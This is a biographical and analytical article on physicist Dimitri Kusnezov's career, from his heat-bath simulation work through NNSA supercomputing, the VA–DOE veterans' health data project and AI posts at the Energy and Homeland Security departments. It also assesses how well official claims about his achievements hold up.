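# Dimitri Kusnezov: from nuclear physics to AI posts at the US Energy and Homeland Security departments

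## From nuclear physics to the weapons agency's supercomputers

Dimitri Kusnezov is an American theoretical nuclear physicist. In 2001 he left the Yale faculty for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency inside the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. He ran the NNSA's supercomputing programme for five years and later became the agency's chief scientist. From 2019 he led the DOE's work on artificial intelligence, and from 2022 to January 2025 he headed research at the Department of Homeland Security.

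Most of the public record of Kusnezov's career comes from official biographies, which agencies write to show their officials at their best. The fullest, NNSA's *Brief Biographical Summary*, is in the House of Representatives' files from 2018. It lists his posts and many achievements, including the world's fastest supercomputers and a halving of computer costs. Several of these claims can be checked against laboratory histories and programme documents, with mixed results.

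The table's entries up to 2018 are based on the NNSA biography. The entries for the later Energy Department posts are based on the Department of Energy's *Brief Biographical Summary* and *Dimitri Kusnezov*, a page from Japan's science and technology agency (JST).

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1988–1991 | Postdoctoral researcher, then instructor, Michigan State University |
| 1991–2001 | Assistant professor, then associate professor (1996), Yale University |
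| 2001–2003 | Programme manager for physics and materials models, NNSA |
| 2003–2008 | Director, Advanced Simulation and Computing, NNSA |
| 2005–2006 | Acting director, Office of Defense Science, NNSA |
| 2008–2010 | Director of research and development for national security science, NNSA |
| From 2010 | Chief scientist, NNSA; also director of science and policy (to 2015) and acting chief information officer (2013) |
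| From 2019 | Head of DOE's AI effort, as deputy under secretary for AI and technology; afterwards in DOE's Office of Science |
| 2022–January 2025 | Under secretary for science and technology, Department of Homeland Security |

Kusnezov earned degrees in physics and pure mathematics from Berkeley in 1982, then spent a year with a nuclear physics group at Jülich in West Germany before starting at Princeton in autumn 1983. After his doctorate in theoretical nuclear physics, he went to Michigan State's cyclotron laboratory. He moved to Yale in 1991, and *Canonical Ensembles from Chaos II* (Kusnezov and Bulgac, 1991) lists it as his address from 1 September of that year.

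### Imitating a heat bath

That preprint belongs to a line of work on simulating particles at constant temperature, which he began at Michigan State with Aurel Bulgac and Wolfgang Bauer. In a simulation that follows Newton's equations for an isolated group of particles, the total energy stays fixed. A real sample in a warm room exchanges heat with its surroundings, so its energy fluctuates while its temperature stays constant. Physicists describe such a sample by the canonical ensemble, in which a state of energy H has a probability proportional to exp(−H/T), where T is the temperature in energy units. Simulating the surroundings atom by atom would take too much computation.

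In 1984, as Sloan, Kusnezov and Bulgac (1991), in *Chaos + Ergodicity + Isothermal Dynamics*, recount, Shuichi Nosé showed that one extra variable could stand in for the whole of the surroundings, and William Hoover then boiled Nosé's scheme down to a friction coefficient. Kusnezov, Bulgac and Bauer, in *Canonical Ensembles from Chaos I*, added two variables, which later papers call "demons". Sergi and Ezra (2010), in *Bulgac-Kusnezov-Nosé-Hoover thermostats*, use a simple form of the equations. For one particle with position q and momentum p in a potential V(q), with demons a and b, and with the masses and Boltzmann's constant set to one, they come down to this:

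dq/dt = p − b·q

dp/dt = −V′(q) − a·p

da/dt = p² − T

db/dt = q·V′(q) − T

Without a and b, the first two lines are ordinary mechanics. The term −a·p acts as friction when a is positive and as a push when a is negative. The third line determines how a changes. While p² exceeds T, the particle is moving too fast for its temperature, so a grows and the friction slows the particle down. When p² drops below T, a falls and, once it is negative, feeds energy back. The demon b works the same way through the particle's position.

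This feedback produces the right probabilities because two effects cancel. Along any path, H + a²/2 + b²/2 changes at the rate −(a + b)T, so the weight exp[−(H + a²/2 + b²/2)/T] grows at the relative rate a + b. The volume of a small cloud of neighbouring starting points shrinks at the same relative rate, so a population of systems that starts in the canonical distribution stays in it. Aoki and Kusnezov, in *Non-Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics of Classical Lattice $\phi^4$ Field Theory*, start by requiring this cancellation and derive the demons' equations from it.

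A simulation, however, follows a single system. Its average over time equals the average over the population only if its path visits every region of possible states and spends time in each in proportion to that region's probability, a property physicists call ergodicity. A regular path, like an idealised planet's orbit, never leaves a thin slice of the possible states and so gives wrong averages. Chaotic motion, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, usually breaks that confinement, which explains the papers' titles. But a chaotic path can still miss some regions, and Sloan and colleagues insist that the path must be ergodic and "not merely a chaotic one".

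Kusnezov and colleagues stated without qualification that their paths were ergodic, but this is not true of every version of the method. Sergi and Ezra tried the simple equations above on a harmonic oscillator (a weight on a spring, which is notoriously hard for such schemes) and found that the motion was apparently not ergodic. Adding a further Nosé variable to regulate the demons fixed this. Their result is only a limited objection to the method, which leaves the form of the coupling open. Aoki and Kusnezov used cubic terms where Sergi and Ezra had used linear ones.

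The method applies to more systems than Nosé's. Models of magnets, for example, use spins, which have no ordinary momentum, so Nosé's scheme does not apply to them directly, but Bulgac and Kusnezov's does. The second "chaos" paper extended the method to systems described by Lie algebras, the mathematics of continuous symmetry. At Yale, Kusnezov and Kenichiro Aoki put demons at the two ends of a chain of up to 8,000 sites, set the ends to different temperatures and studied the heat flow between them. The standard linear theory of heat conduction held for quite steep temperature gradients. It failed where the temperature changed by about a tenth over the distance a disturbance travels between collisions, at which point local temperature was no longer clearly defined.

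### Weapons without tests

Three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do the scientific work on nuclear weapons for NNSA. Until 1992 they could resolve doubts about a weapon by exploding one underground in Nevada. A moratorium on US tests began on 2 October of that year, according to NNSA's *Advanced Simulation and Computing Program Plan FY07/08* (2008). The government also stopped producing new weapons, so warheads that designers had expected to replace about every 25 years had to last much longer. The stockpile stewardship programme now uses simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions to assess whether they still work.

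Designers had used computer codes before 1992, but in a supporting role. McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who ran computing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), describe the practice in their history, *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*. If a simulation disagreed with a test, designers adjusted the code until it matched, then trusted it for similar devices under similar conditions. Ageing takes a weapon outside those conditions. In a ten-year strategy, NNSA accepted the old codes for interpolating between known results but called extrapolation with them "certainly perilous". Ageing also produces effects that are inherently three-dimensional, while the working codes of the early 1990s had one or two dimensions. Removing the adjustable parameters and adding the third dimension made the problems thousands to millions of times larger.

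In 1995 the department therefore started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which was renamed Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) in 2002. The goal was to run a basic three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon within a decade, on a computer running at 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. When Kusnezov joined in late 2001 to manage the physics and materials models for the simulation codes, the program's largest machine, ASCI White, had a peak speed of 12.3 teraflops.

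### The record machines

He took over as director in 2003, during a political row. The year before, Japan's Earth Simulator, a computer for climate research, had run the standard Linpack speed test at 36.5 teraflops, almost five times ASCI White's result. Critics accused ASCI of losing America's lead in computing after years of heavy spending, and a Senate staffer spent a day at Livermore grilling the managers. The laboratory replied that the Earth Simulator had cost about $600 million with its building and relied on specialised processors that used a lot of power, while White had cost under $100 million. ASCI held that only ordinary commercial processors were affordable in the long run.

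McCoy and colleagues admit that this reply persuaded hardly anyone. A new record did persuade people in November 2004, when a quarter of Livermore's unfinished Blue Gene/L, a portion worth about $20 million, reached 70.72 teraflops and took first place in the world ranking. They also admit that the record did not really answer the critics, because Blue Gene/L could not run the range of physics that the Earth Simulator could. It used many simple low-power processors, which suit calculations that split into nearly independent pieces.

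According to NNSA's biography, Kusnezov was responsible for delivering the Blue Gene family of supercomputers. The design was IBM's, an extension of a protein-folding machine that its engineer Alan Gara had in mind. Mark Seager and Dave Nowak of Livermore saw its potential on a visit in 2001. Michel McCoy then proposed that the tender for a larger machine also invite bidders to offer other promising technology, and Kusnezov backed the idea. Blue Gene/L was nearly cancelled when budgets tightened, and in a later book McCoy and colleagues credit its survival to Kusnezov's "vision and courage". His programme funded their work for years, and they thank him and four later directors by name, so some praise is to be expected. Elsewhere in the book, they also attribute the rescue to Thunder, a cheap Livermore cluster whose success forced IBM to cut its prices. Still, the evidence suggests that Kusnezov,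 as programme director, protected a risky purchase that other people had designed.

The larger machine in that tender was Purple. According to the biography, Kusnezov met the ten-year goal of a 100-teraflop supercomputer with it in 2005. Purple's peak was 92.78 teraflops, because Livermore chose not to take money from other weapons work to buy the last seven. The $230 million set aside for Purple had become hard to defend, since Thunder had ranked second in the world for under $20 million and Seager estimated that he could build a 90-teraflop cluster for about $80 million. Kusnezov was also asking the laboratories for savings, and after renegotiation Purple cost less than $150 million. NNSA's 2008 plan, which lists Kusnezov as its contact, gives Purple's speed as 100 teraflops, rounded up. Blue Gene/L sustained more than 100 teraflops in 2005, but on a materials science simulation of molten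 tantalum solidifying, not on a whole-weapon calculation. Three-dimensional simulations at a resolution good enough for design became routine about 15 years later.

The claim to the first petaflop machine (a quadrillion operations a second) refers to Roadrunner, which IBM and Los Alamos built. It replaced Blue Gene/L at the top of the ranking in June 2008, the year Kusnezov left the directorship. McCoy and colleagues confirm that Roadrunner was first, but add that using it for weapons work proved "unsustainably taxing". This judgment comes from a rival laboratory, though McCoy and colleagues also credit Roadrunner with helping to move ASC towards bolder designs.

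### Shared clusters and the 50 per cent saving

Most daily work at the laboratories consisted of smaller two-dimensional runs that did not need a record-setting supercomputer, and running them on one delayed the big jobs. Each laboratory bought its own mid-sized clusters for this work, with its own software. According to his NNSA biography, Kusnezov created the Tri-Lab Capacity Computing initiative in 2006, which replaced these separate purchases with joint purchases of identical clusters and cut the total cost of owning the computers by 50 per cent.

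Several documents bear on that number, but none is an audit of what the shared clusters ended up costing. In *Total Cost of Ownership of Linux/Open Source Software*, Meisner and Slocomb (2006) compared machines the laboratories already had. Vendors' systems cost $2.75 million a teraflop to buy and integrate, while clusters running the free operating system Linux cost $1.41 million, or 49 per cent less. One vendor machine was old, and adjusting for its age reduced the saving to 35 per cent. The vendor systems were also mostly very large, one-of-a-kind machines, so the comparison overstates the clusters' advantage. Meisner and Slocomb wrote before the joint purchases and predicted that those would save more.

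HPCwire (2007), a trade publication, reported ASC's estimate of a 30 to 50 per cent saving against normal practice, made before the laboratories had deployed the first joint clusters. Kusnezov told FedTech (2008), another trade publication, that the new clusters were ten times as cost-effective as the agency's traditional supercomputers. The price in that article, less than $70 a teraflop, must be a misprint, because LLNL's *The Tri-Lab Linux Capacity Cluster (TLCC)* gives just under $17,000 a teraflop for the second joint purchase, about four years later. LLNL's *TOSS speeding commodity cluster computing* reports that common hardware "greatly reduced" the time and cost of installing each cluster, but gives no percentage. The saving therefore looks real, but 50 per cent is the top of a forecast range.

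Who deserves credit for the change is less clear. McCoy and colleagues give the credit at headquarters to Bob Meisner, who doubted the value of buying anything but giant machines until he saw Livermore's clusters, and who persuaded Congress to accept the change. They date the decision to 2007. Meisner worked in Kusnezov's office and later succeeded him. As director, Kusnezov was responsible for the initiative and argued for it in public, but the software came largely from Livermore and the modular building-block design from Sandia.

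### How far to trust a prediction

Cheap computing time matters to stewardship because one simulation, however detailed, gives a single answer without showing how wrong it might be. Uncertainty quantification estimates that possible error. *Testimony of Dr. Dimitri Kusnezov* (Kusnezov, 2018), given to Congress, compares it to the cone that forecasters draw around a hurricane's expected track.

In an invented example, a weapon fails if one of its parts delivers less than 10 units of energy. The designers know the part's inputs only roughly, such as a density to within one per cent and a reaction rate to within five. They run the code a thousand times, each time drawing new values for the inputs from their plausible ranges. The results centre on 16 units, and nearly all fall between 13 and 19. The margin is the difference between the best estimate and the minimum, 16 − 10 = 6, and the uncertainty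 is half the width of the spread, 3. Dividing the margin by the uncertainty gives a confidence ratio of 2, so even a pessimistic result is above the minimum.

As the part ages, the best estimate drops to 14, and the spread widens to 4 either way because there is little data on old material. The margin above the failure line is now 4, the same as the spread, so the ratio is 1 and the bottom of the range touches the failure line. Somebody then has to replace the part or pay for an experiment that narrows the spread. The method is weak against errors that every run shares. If a thousand runs use the same wrong equation, their results will agree with one another, and only a comparison with experiment can reveal the error.

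In 2001, the weapons laboratories began work on a common version of this method, the quantification of margins and uncertainties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was dissatisfied with progress. *Nuclear Weapons*, its February 2006 report to a House subcommittee, told NNSA to refine the approach and manage it more effectively. In its 2008 plan, NNSA described the method as the one its defence programmes used to assess weapons, and made measuring the uncertainty of simulation results a strategic goal.

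The Predictive Capability Framework belongs to the same effort. A later ASC plan from NNSA describes it as a tool for scheduling scientific work so that simulation and the experimental programmes address the same hard problems together. According to NNSA's biography, Kusnezov created it in 2006. McCoy and colleagues write that once Purple had moved to classified work, Kusnezov asked Livermore's programmers to "take the machine" and do something striking with it. They simulated thermonuclear burn in a weapon's first stage, in two dimensions and at a resolution nobody had reached before. By their account, the results led NNSA to start a national research initiative on the process, and discussions around that initiative led to the framework.

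This supports the claim that he started the work. But 2006 seems early for a framework that grew out of Purple's results, since NNSA's plan had Purple entering general service only around fiscal year 2007. Three-dimensional runs later showed that some of the effects in the two-dimensional runs were much weaker than they had appeared. This disappointed the people who thought they had found something, and it vindicated ASCI's original insistence on three dimensions.

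By 2018 Kusnezov himself was describing the method's limits to Congress. He said the laboratories had no way to combine their vast experimental and simulated data into a measure of confidence, and left much of it unused. He suggested AI as perhaps the only solution.

### Chief scientist

Kusnezov became NNSA's chief scientist in 2010. According to the biography, that year he designed and led the first joint governance of the nation's national security science base, through a Mission Executive Council under a charter that the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence signed at cabinet level. The biography is the only source for his role in the council and in a 2009 partnership with the intelligence agencies to assess foreign nuclear weapons, though secrecy would explain the thin public record of the partnership. His best publicly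 documented work from this period was outside weapons. In 2016 he helped start MVP-CHAMPION, a joint project with the Department of Veterans Affairs to analyse veterans' genetic and health records on the Energy Department's supercomputers.

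## The veterans' health data project and the Energy Department's AI office

The Million Veteran Program is a research project of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. Volunteers give blood for genetic analysis and let researchers study their medical records. By 2018 about 600,000 veterans had joined, and the VA also held electronic records on more than 20 million patients, but it lacked the computers to analyse so much data. In Health Data Management's *VA, DOE join forces to harness power of big health data*, Michael Gaziano, a principal investigator of the program, gives this lack of computing power as the main reason for working with the Energy Department.

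Kusnezov's starting point was the Cancer Moonshot, the Obama administration's campaign to speed up cancer research, whose data and technology track he co-led in 2016. He told Congress in May 2018 that the track's persistent problem was that plenty of medical data existed but hardly anyone could get at it. Early in 2016, after calls and meetings between the Energy Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the White House, a small team from the Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories visited the VA's researchers in Boston. The two departments' secretaries signed a statement of principles that June. The project's full name is Million Veteran Program Computational Health Analytics for Medical Precision to Improve Outcomes Now, or MVP-CHAMPION. Kusnezov tells most of this story as "we", so it is hard to separate his part from his colleagues'.

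### The data and the safeguards

The VA began sending data in November 2016, under an agreement worth about $3.4 million. The first batches combined genetic data with health records and went to a secure enclave at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In April 2017 the departments expanded the plan into the Big Data Science Initiative. Kusnezov's list of intended sources included death records, Medicare and Medicaid claims, medical images, readings from wearable devices, and social and environmental data. By May 2018 eight laboratories were taking part, and Kusnezov expected Argonne and Livermore to hold further copies of the data.

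The VA requested $27 million for 2019 to cover both CHAMPION and a newer companion programme, but actual spending was slower. A Congressional Budget Office estimate, printed in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Department of Energy Veterans’ Health Initiative Act* (2019), put the VA's spending on such work since 2017 at $15 million.

Members of Congress pressed Kusnezov on privacy at the May 2018 hearing (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Empowering U.S. Veterans Through Technology*, hearing transcript, 2018). He told them that the enclave met the requirements of federal health-privacy law and that an outside party reviewed its security every year. Staff at a laboratory that held the data were not automatically allowed to see it. Scientists had to complete training, and the VA decided which members of each joint team got access. Ethics boards monitored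 whether the teams kept to their approved purpose.

Kusnezov said the technical side of access to the records was working, but the departments were still settling the rules. A medical researcher normally asks an ethics board for the records relevant to a specific question. Machine-learning software searches for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, so it may need access to all the records. This also makes consent difficult, because a volunteer cannot be told in advance exactly what the search will look for.

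A government scientist who had worked for the VA had made a fortune from a hepatitis C drug that veterans then could not afford, and Representative Jerry McNerney asked how the project would prevent a repeat. Kusnezov replied that its tools would be open source and that work with companies would stay "precompetitive", meaning that other firms could join. Neither commitment limited the price of any drug a company might later develop from the findings.

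### The case for building AI into supercomputers

Kusnezov wanted more from the project than better health care. In his testimony, he also made an argument about the future of the Energy Department's own computers.

1. Ordinary chips are no longer improving at the old pace. For decades engineers could count on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the returns were diminishing.
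2. Experiments and simulations produce more data than people can examine.
3. Supercomputing treats uncertainty as an afterthought. A code produces its prediction first, and scientists estimate how far to trust it afterwards.
4. AI can find patterns in large data sets without being told what to look for, so the department should build it into its machines and codes.
5. Medical data are hard enough to force the change. Veterans' records mix genes, images, handwritten notes and decades of treatment, and they come with specialists who know what the data mean. Kusnezov told the hearing that existing AI tools "break rather easily" on data of this size.

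The first two premises are fairly uncontroversial. The weak step is from the third to the fourth. Finding a pattern in a billion records does not measure how likely the pattern is to be wrong, and a learned model needs its own uncertainty estimate just as a physics code does. Kusnezov was proposing a research direction and did not claim to have a method. The fifth premise also assumes that better computers can fix what makes medical data difficult. Some of the difficulty comes from missing entries, copied-and-pasted notes and patients who also see doctors outside the VA, which are not problems in nuclear weapons simulations.

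His only performance evidence was a preliminary test on brain scans of people with head injuries. The analysis took four hours on a half-petaflop supercomputer equipped for AI, while traditional methods took days to process one person's scan. He gave no accuracy figures and did not say what hardware the traditional methods ran on. The test was promising but inconclusive, because the gain could have come from the AI, the bigger computer or both.

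### What the project produced

In April 2017 doctors and scientists from both departments chose three targets for early results: preventing suicide, telling lethal prostate cancers from harmless ones, and predicting heart disease. Justice, McMahon and colleagues (2024), in *A landmark federal interagency collaboration to promote data science in health care*, report that the teams needed two years to deal with regulations and technical problems and to find a common language. Funding for the three projects ran from October 2019 to August 2022, and Kusnezov had already moved to his AI post when it began. Justice and her co-authors, who helped lead the work, put the collaboration's total cost at $79.6 million.

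The VA already used a statistical model, REACH VET, to identify patients at high risk of suicide. The CHAMPION team developed a new model from the records of 4.2 million veterans, comparing people who had died by suicide or attempted it with similar people who had not, and then tested its predictions on later periods. The new model identified high-risk groups more accurately than REACH VET and remained accurate over time. Software that analyzed doctors' notes also found nine kinds of life event linked to risk, including losing housing, trouble with the law and access to lethal means. The coded parts of the record do not capture these events systematically.

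In 2024 Justice and colleagues were still working with the VA to add these factors to REACH VET. The VA has since added genetic and clinical markers from the Million Veteran Program to the model, according to *Inside the Million Veteran Program’s Growth and What It Means for VA* (2025). The article credits the program as a whole, so CHAMPION's contribution is uncertain. Better identification of people at risk may not reduce deaths, and showing that it does would require a trial or a careful before-and-after comparison.

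About three-quarters of men diagnosed with prostate cancer have a cancer that has not spread and is unlikely to kill them, but treatment can still harm them. The team tested a polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, in men of different ancestries. The score helped distinguish the risk of aggressive cancer among men of African ancestry, and a clinical trial is now using it. A second tool estimates a patient's chance of dying from something else first, which matters when a doctor is deciding whether to treat a slow-growing cancer. The team put this tool on a public website for clinicians in May 2024, and more than 300 people used it in three months. It relies on conventional statistics. The team also had machine-learning versions that were better at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but had not decided whether this was worth the loss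 of transparency.

The gain for heart disease was small. Researchers test such models on pairs of people, one who developed the disease and one who did not, and measure how often the model gives the first person the higher risk. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A model using age, blood pressure, smoking and similar factors was right 73.3 per cent of the time, and adding polygenic scores for heart disease and stroke raised that to 75.5 per cent. The heart disease score worked mainly for people of European descent, and the team judged it too early for use in clinics.

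All three projects contributed to the largest result, a study of 635,969 veterans. Using Oak Ridge's Summit and Andes computers, the team checked 44 million genetic variants for links to 2,068 diseases and other traits, running more than 350 billion tests. They found 38,270 independent variants associated with at least one trait. Nearly a third of the participants were of non-European ancestry, a group that genetic research has often neglected, and 2,069 of the associations appeared only in these participants. An association does not show that a variant causes a disease, but further analysis narrowed 6,318 of the signals to probable causes.

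A related study of opioid addiction won the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, supercomputing's main award. The partners also opened a public library of more than 6,000 entries on how to identify particular conditions in health records, so that other researchers would not have to start from scratch.

These results support only part of Kusnezov's argument. Supercomputers helped with the genetic study, but it consisted of standard statistical tests repeated on an enormous scale, so it is better evidence for the value of big computers than for the value of AI. The suicide model did use AI, but Justice and colleagues could rerun the whole calculation in about six hours on six computing nodes, a tiny fraction of a machine like Summit. That was less time than it took to extract the blood pressure readings from the VA's database. Justice and colleagues also conclude that choosing the right factors often matters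 more than choosing the right technique, and that a simpler model can often match a complex one.

The best example in support of Kusnezov's view is a language model that the team was training in 2024 on 1.7 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of veterans' clinical notes. This was too much for the enclave's own computers, so the team removed identifying details from the notes, encrypted them and moved the training to Frontier, a leading supercomputer with a protected area for sensitive data. Using such a machine for AI on medical data was much as Kusnezov had described. The project required a change in security, but its reported results do not show that medical data reshaped the design of the machines or gave physicists the measure of confidence he said they lacked.

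Medical images also played a smaller part than his testimony suggested. The VA does not keep them in one place, so the team worked with about 200,000 chest X-rays from Boston.

Eight more projects started in 2023, on subjects including lung cancer screening, heart failure and the side effects of antipsychotic drugs. *Increasing value in the Veterans Affairs Healthcare System (VA) with precision health* (Justice, McMahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings as "poised for near-term application". Ten years after the first meetings, the project had produced a good deal of research and a few tools in use or on trial, but most of the promised improvement in veterans' care was still to come.

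### From H.R. 6398 to the Energy Act

Funding was a problem throughout, partly because Congress does not let the Energy Department spend its own appropriations on medical research, so the VA had to pay for the health work. In July 2018, two months after Kusnezov testified, Representative Ralph Norman introduced H.R. 6398 to give the partnership a firmer legal basis.

The bill would have had the VA devote $27 million to joint research over five years. It would also have had the Energy Department spend $52 million over two years on a pilot programme in AI and data analysis, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Department of Energy Veterans’ Health Initiative Act* (2018). Both sums had to come out of existing budgets. The committee wanted NNSA to pay half the cost of the pilot because the methods might help with stockpile stewardship, a rationale close to Kusnezov's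 own.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on 25 September 2018. The version in the Congressional Record, *Department of Energy Veterans' Health Initiative Act* (2018), adds to the committee's text a clause on following the VA's rules for privacy and informed consent. A Senate committee held a hearing in November, but the Senate did not pass the bill before that Congress ended. Supporters tried again in 2019 with S. 143 in the Senate and H.R. 617 in the House.

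Similar provisions became law on 27 December 2020, as section 9008 of the Energy Act of 2020. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Veterans’ health initiative*, keeps the privacy clause and authorises $27 million for the VA's part for 2021 only, and $15 million a year until 2025 for the Energy Department to develop general data tools. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, and the law did not end the Energy Department's dependence on the VA. In 2024 Justice and colleagues still called the restriction on its funds a major challenge, and they had found no money to continue beyond the eight new projects.

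### The AI and Technology Office

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to make AI a research priority. That September Energy Secretary Rick Perry, who had given his own blood and records to the Million Veteran Program, created the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) to coordinate the many AI projects that the department's laboratories and programme offices already had. Most of the research money stayed with the programmes.

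Kusnezov oversaw the department's AI effort as deputy under secretary for AI and technology. The department's AI office, AITO, also had its own director, first Cheryl Ingstad, who came from the manufacturer 3M in 2020, and later Pamela Isom, so several people share credit for its work. In August 2020, the department and Microsoft launched the First Five Consortium to develop AI tools for emergency crews. Its name refers to the first five minutes of the response to a disaster. The consortium fell within Kusnezov's area of responsibility, but he shares credit for it with others and did not necessarily originate it.

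Official biographies disagree about when he left the AI post for the department's Office of Science.

In December 2023 the department set up the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, separate from AITO, which also handled AI policy, along with fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to build a shared AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, was chosen to lead it.

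## Running research at the Department of Homeland Security, 2022–2025

On 17 November 2021 President Biden announced he would nominate Kusnezov, then working on emerging technologies at the Energy Department, as under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The post had lacked a Senate-confirmed holder for years. William Bryan had been acting under secretary for four years, according to Defense Daily's *Biden Nominates DoE Artificial Intelligence Official To Run DHS S&T*. When he left in May 2021, Kathryn Coulter Mitchell, previously the directorate's chief of staff, took over.

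The Senate's homeland security committee held Kusnezov's hearing on 3 February 2022 and later approved him by 10 votes to 1. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cast the only vote against him, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Panel Advances OMB, DHS Nominees*. The full Senate confirmed him without a recorded vote on 8 September, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022), though some accounts give the date as 29 September. His biography at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where he later worked, also dates his service from 8 September (*Dimitri Kusnezov, PhD*).

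### Influence without command

DHS is a collection of large agencies. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staffs the border crossings, and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) handles major criminal cases. The Science and Technology Directorate (S&T) does research, development and testing for all of them and for emergency crews across the country. Its under secretary is also the secretary's science adviser.

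S&T could build a tool or test a machine, but Kusnezov did not command the agencies that would have to use it, and a rule for the whole department needed the secretary's authority. He had much more leverage at NNSA, where his programme paid for the computers that the weapons laboratories ran.

StreamView, a program for sorting data from livestreamed child abuse, shows how long a handover could take. S&T and HSI started work on it in 2019, before Kusnezov arrived, and two HSI field offices used a prototype from 2021. According to S&T's own account, republished in Forensic Magazine's *Fighting Human Trafficking in Real-time*, HSI's Innovation Lab did not add StreamView to its operational systems until January 2025, the month Kusnezov left. In March the lab decided that the program would fit better in HSI's Cyber Crimes Center, so it had to move again before field offices across the country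 could use it.

### The AI Task Force

On 20 April 2023 the secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, sent Kusnezov a memorandum setting up a department-wide AI Task Force. ChatGPT had brought AI to public attention a few months earlier. Mayorkas argued that AI would "drastically alter the threat landscape" and also give the department better tools. He asked Kusnezov to co-chair the task force with Eric Hysen, the chief information officer, for one year, with a possible extension.

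The memorandum listed four tasks, which FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security* summarises:

- use AI to screen cargo and identify goods made with forced labour;
- use it to detect fentanyl shipments and the chemicals that go into the drug, and to find weak points in the criminal networks;
- use it to identify and rescue victims of online child sexual abuse and to catch the perpetrators;
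- work with industry, universities and other agencies to assess how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The Task Force had to produce a plan with milestones within about two months and then report regularly on its progress. Its first three tasks applied AI to existing DHS work, and only the fourth was mainly about danger from AI.

Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on technology, objected within a month. In a letter to Mayorkas, published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), she complained that the memorandum never mentioned "border security" or illegal immigration, and that another task force would further fragment the federal approach to AI. She was right about the wording, but much of the work on cargo and fentanyl takes place at the border, so the omission was narrower than she suggested. Her complaint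 about fragmentation was harder to answer, because the White House and the Commerce Department were drafting their own AI policies.

Hysen testified before Mace's subcommittee that September and began with a case at the border. His written statement, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (Hysen, 2023), described a car that drove up to the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, where officers have less than a minute to assess each vehicle. A CBP machine-learning model took under 1.4 seconds to detect a suspicious pattern in the car's crossing history. An officer sent the car for a closer inspection, which turned up more than 75 kilograms of drugs. Alerts from such models had led to 240 seizures so far that year.

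Hysen did not give the number of alerts, which is needed to judge how accurate the models were. If the 240 seizures came from 1,000 searches, the models were right about one time in four, but if they came from 100,000, officers stopped more than 400 innocent drivers for each success. The models were CBP's own, so they are evidence that AI was useful to DHS, but not that the Task Force had achieved anything yet.

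### Who did what

Hysen told the subcommittee that he led the Task Force "alongside" the under secretary, and the published documents do not describe a formal division of labour between them. In practice, Hysen represented the policy work in public. Mayorkas named him the department's first chief AI officer on the day of the hearing, and his office supervised the trials of generative AI, which produces text or images. S&T contributed research and testing. The department's civil rights office led a Responsible Use Group, which advised on risks to individual rights in the Task Force's projects.

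DHS (2023) credits the Task Force with two policies. One, Policy Statement 139-06, which Mayorkas signed in August 2023, covers how the department buys and uses AI. It forbids the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, disability and other characteristics in AI systems that make or support decisions. Congress had ordered DHS to write such a policy, so the Task Force supplied its content but did not initiate it. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023) quotes a further promise not to use AI for "improper systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale monitoring". The words "inappropriate" and "improper" leave the department a lot of room to decide what the bans cover.

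Directive 026-11, on face recognition, sets more concrete rules. It requires testing for bias in all uses, lets US citizens opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement, and bars officers from taking enforcement action based on a face match alone. The testing requirement mattered most for Kusnezov because S&T ran the department's face-recognition test site, and an agency that might have ignored S&T's advice now had to show that its equipment worked.

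The Task Force also sponsored trials in which employees would use generative AI to look up policies, research complicated subjects and draft routine documents. By the end of October 2024, DHS had completed three generative AI pilots and hired 31 of a planned 50 specialists for a new AI Corps. Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden's AI order* (2024) reports that the department believed the pilots had shown the tools' limitations as well as their usefulness.

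### The executive order and the plan for a testbed

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave DHS perhaps the longest list of duties of any department, according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*. It directed the secretary, rather than S&T, to lead an assessment of how AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The secretary also had to turn the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines for the companies that run that infrastructure.

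The AI roadmap that Mayorkas and Hysen presented in March 2024 put S&T in charge of building the department's means of testing AI, Federal News Network reported. S&T would convene a working group on testing and create a "federated AI testbed" to give DHS agencies independent assessments. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the first stage was to choose an initial use, get the testbed running and write a five-year plan. Kusnezov shared this priority, saying in a 2024 interview for AFCEA's *Leveraging AI To Keep Pace With Nonlinear Change* that he wanted DHS to have go-to places for testing and evaluating new technology.

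### The fiftyfold claim

In the same AFCEA interview, Kusnezov said that over the past year AI tools had brought "a 50 times improvement in the speed-up" of leads in child-exploitation cases. He added that work which used to take three years and a great deal of labour now took days.

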